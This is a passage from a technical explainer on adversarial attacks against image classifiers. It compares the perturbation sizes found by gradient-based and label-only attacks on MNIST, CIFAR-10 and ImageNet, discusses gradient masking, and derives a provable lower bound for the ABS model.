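| MNIST, adversarial training | 4.79 | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| MNIST, provable L∞ defence | 4.06 | 2.89 | 2.31 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet at 64×64, logit pairing | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

On three of the networks, the perturbations Carlini–Wagner finds are within about 10% of the size of the new attack's. On the adversarially trained MNIST network they are 2.8 times as large, even though Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 combinations of settings for Carlini–Wagner and ran each five times. Full access to a network therefore doesn't guarantee a result near the minimum, and the values in the last column may not be the minimum either.

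Requiring a target class increases the distance more when there are many classes. The Brendel–Bethge attack's median untargeted distance is 1.15 on the MNIST network and 0.13 on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Its median targeted distance is about 1.5 times as large on the MNIST network and three times as large on the ResNet-50.

A distance of 0.40 on a 224-pixel ImageNet image is a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of a brightness step, but an ordinary image file stores only whole steps. Carlini and Wagner round their images to whole steps and, where rounding undoes the attack, repair it by changing one value at a time. The smallest perturbation that can be saved in an ordinary file is therefore probably larger than the one in the table.

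### The gap in L2 distance

In the paper that introduced the Boundary Attack, Brendel and colleagues compared it with Carlini–Wagner in the targeted setting. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet, and gave both attacks the same target classes. The table gives their score (the median squared distance per value) and the L2 distance it implies for pixel values between 0 and 1.

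| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, score | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Boundary Attack, score | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 distance | 1.94 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Boundary Attack, L2 distance | 2.26 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Extra distance of the Boundary Attack | 16% | 5% | 32% |

These gaps are small for an attack that uses only labels. In a later summary, Brendel and colleagues report that the attack's median perturbation was within a factor of two of the best competing attack's in all their tests, targeted and untargeted. The largest L2 gap in the published tables is the 32% on VGG-19.

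The gap to the true minimum is probably larger, because Carlini–Wagner ran with its default settings. Without a target class, the Boundary Attack got closer to the original than Carlini–Wagner on four of five networks, so Carlini–Wagner had not found the minimum on those four. On a ResNet-50, Carlini–Wagner's untargeted distance was 0.18 with default settings and 0.14 when tuned in the 2019 study, though the two studies used different images.

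The small gaps also depend on very long runs. The paper gives no counts for the targeted tests, but in the untargeted tests the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries, while Carlini–Wagner made 16,000 predictions and computed 16,000 gradients. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients.

At ordinary query budgets, the attacks fall much further short. In Tashiro and colleagues' targeted tests on a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's perturbation was 18.3 after 10,000 queries, and that of Boundary-ODS, which uses surrogate models, was 3.8. These are about 46 and 10 times the Brendel–Bethge median of 0.40. The multiples are rough because the images, and possibly the choice of target classes, differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 46.

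### The gap in L0 distance

For sparse attacks, the comparison comes from the tests of RLGPA, the attack that restores groups of values. Zhou and colleagues included two attacks that use gradients, σ-zero and PGD₀. σ-zero replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can reduce it. PGD₀ keeps only the largest changes after each gradient step.

In targeted attacks, σ-zero reaches a median sparsity of 0.0036 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0009 on ImageNet, or about 11 and 135 changed colour values. Pointwise's medians at full budget are about 62 and 730 times larger, SparseEvo's are 5 and 8 times larger, and RLGPA's are 2.4 and 3.8 times larger. The multiples for Pointwise understate its shortfall, because its reported medians are lower than the published procedure could reach in that many queries. Even an attack that successfully restored one value with every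 query would end at 97 and 960 times σ-zero's medians.

The published σ-zero is untargeted. Zhou and colleagues made the targeted version by changing its loss to favour the target class, and they say it is not an official σ-zero result. If their version misses the smallest perturbation, the label-only attacks will look closer to the minimum than they are.

The gap widens when the limit is strict. If at most 0.1% of the values may change, or about 150 on ImageNet, targeted σ-zero succeeds on 60.5% of images against a ResNet-50. RLGPA succeeds on 3.5%, at both half and full budget, and SparseEvo on 0.5%. PGD₀ uses gradients but succeeds on 1%, and its medians are also higher than RLGPA's on both data sets. A well-organised search using labels can therefore beat a cruder one using gradients.

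### Why the attacks fall short

On a flat boundary, blending the original image with an image of the target class cannot get the perturbation below d/cos θ, however many queries the attacker makes along the same line. Here d is the shortest distance from the original image to the boundary, and θ is the angle between that shortest path and the blending line.

Pixel restoration has a milder form of this limitation because it must take each value from one of the two images, whereas σ-zero can set a value to anything in the valid range.

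A converged Boundary Attack or Pointwise run ends at a local minimum. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, Pointwise changed a median of about 18 values, while σ-zero needed four. The Pointwise median was the same after 200 queries as after 500, which suggests that most runs had finished by then. Once a run has converged, extra queries help only if they are used to start a new one.

Gradient-based attacks also benefit from repetition. Brendel and colleagues normally ran theirs five times with each of eight settings and kept the best result. Using only one setting lowered performance by about 4%, and using one setting and one run lowered it by 15% to 19%.

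In the targeted tests, Pointwise's median perturbation size was still falling fast when the queries ran out, so the attack had not reached a local minimum. The same is true of the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump at the query budgets used in most published tests.

More queries directly help only an attack that has run out of budget, and only until it reaches the nearest local minimum. Nobody has published how many values targeted Pointwise would still have changed at that minimum on an ImageNet photograph, so it is unknown how much of the factor of 730 would disappear. Doubling the budget is a simple way to test which problem an attack has. If the distance barely changes, the attacker should change the starting point or the method.

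### What a weak attack does to a robustness measurement

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, so when it misses the smallest one, the network appears more robust than it is. To reduce this error, Schott and colleagues ran many untargeted attacks on their six MNIST classifiers and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The table compares the median size of these perturbations with the results of two of the label-only attacks on their own.

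| Classifier | Median L2, best of all attacks | Boundary Attack alone | Pointwise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.1 | 1.1 times as far | 3.1 times |
| Plain network, rounded input | 0.9 | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Mądry and colleagues | 1.4 | equal | 1.4 times |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 | 4.6 times | 2.4 times |
| ABS | 2.3 | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

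The error differs so much between classifiers that it changes their robustness ranking. Binary ABS is by far the most robust of the six when judged by the Boundary Attack alone, with a median perturbation of 6.0, but it ranks fourth when all attacks are combined. The smallest perturbations for Binary ABS came mostly from attacks that estimated gradients from the classifier's scores, which a label-only attacker cannot see.

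### Where gradients fail

The error went the other way on the network of Mądry and colleagues. They had trained it against L∞ changes but also tested it with projected gradient descent (PGD) under a limit on L2 distance. PGD follows the gradient and returns to the permitted region after each step. Mądry and colleagues reported "quite good accuracy" even at a limit of 4.5, and Schott and colleagues read a median distance of more than 5 from their graph.

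In Schott and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack found a median perturbation of 1.4, and even Pointwise reached 1.9. The best attack that used the network's own gradients reached 4.8, close to the original claim. A researcher who ran only the study's gradient attacks would have overstated the network's robustness more than threefold.

The Brendel–Bethge attack later used the network's gradients to reach 1.15, so they were useful in at least some regions. Brendel and colleagues suggest that attacks such as Carlini–Wagner get stuck because they cross regions far from the boundary, where gradients can be misleading. An attack that starts in the wrong class and stays near the boundary avoids those regions.

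PGD can overestimate a network's robustness even when many restarts give similar results. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, under the L∞ limit, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, while acknowledging that isolated exceptions could exist. At an L∞ limit of 0.33, slightly above the one used in training, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 60.1%, and the Brendel–Bethge attack reduced it to 49.1%.

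Defensive distillation hides gradients more completely. During training, the network divides its scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. After training it skips the division, so the scores are much larger and the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. Small changes to the image then barely affect the loss, so its gradient nearly vanishes. This cut the success rate of earlier gradient attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner restored it to 100% by taking gradients from the raw scores, but they had to know where the useful gradient was, which a label-only attacker does not.

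This makes label-only attacks a useful check even for researchers with full access to the network. If a label-only attack finds a smaller perturbation than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack has failed to find the smallest one. The reverse result is less informative, as the figures for Binary ABS show.

### A proven lower bound

Showing that no closer adversarial image exists requires a lower bound, a distance within which the label provably cannot change. No collection of attacks can provide one. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that proving such a bound was much harder than attacking and that all attempts had needed approximations.

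The design of ABS, which compares the input with the best drawing that each digit's generator can make, allows such a bound. Suppose the closest drawing of the correct digit is at distance d_y from the image, and the closest drawing of another digit c is at distance d_c. Changing the image by ε can increase the first distance by at most ε and reduce the second by at most ε. If we ignore a term that penalises unusual drawings, digit c therefore cannot win until

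ε ≥ (d_c − d_y)/2

If the closest drawing of the correct digit is 4 away and the closest drawing of any other digit is 6 away, no change smaller than 1 can alter the label. Schott and colleagues' full formula also includes the penalty term and takes the minimum over all wrong digits.

The average lower bound over the MNIST test images was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. All attacks combined gave a median of 2.3 for ABS, so the smallest perturbation for a typical image is probably between about 0.7 and 2.3. That puts the Boundary Attack's median of 2.6 at 1.1 to 3.8 times the minimum, and Pointwise's median of 4.8 at 2 to 7 times. These ranges are approximate because they compare a mean bound with median attack distances.

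The bound also depends on finding the closest drawing of every wrong digit. Schott and colleagues search for it numerically and say that the search generally comes very close to the optimum. If the search missed a closer drawing, both d_c and the bound would be too large. The bound also holds for every target class, although the smallest targeted perturbation may be much larger.
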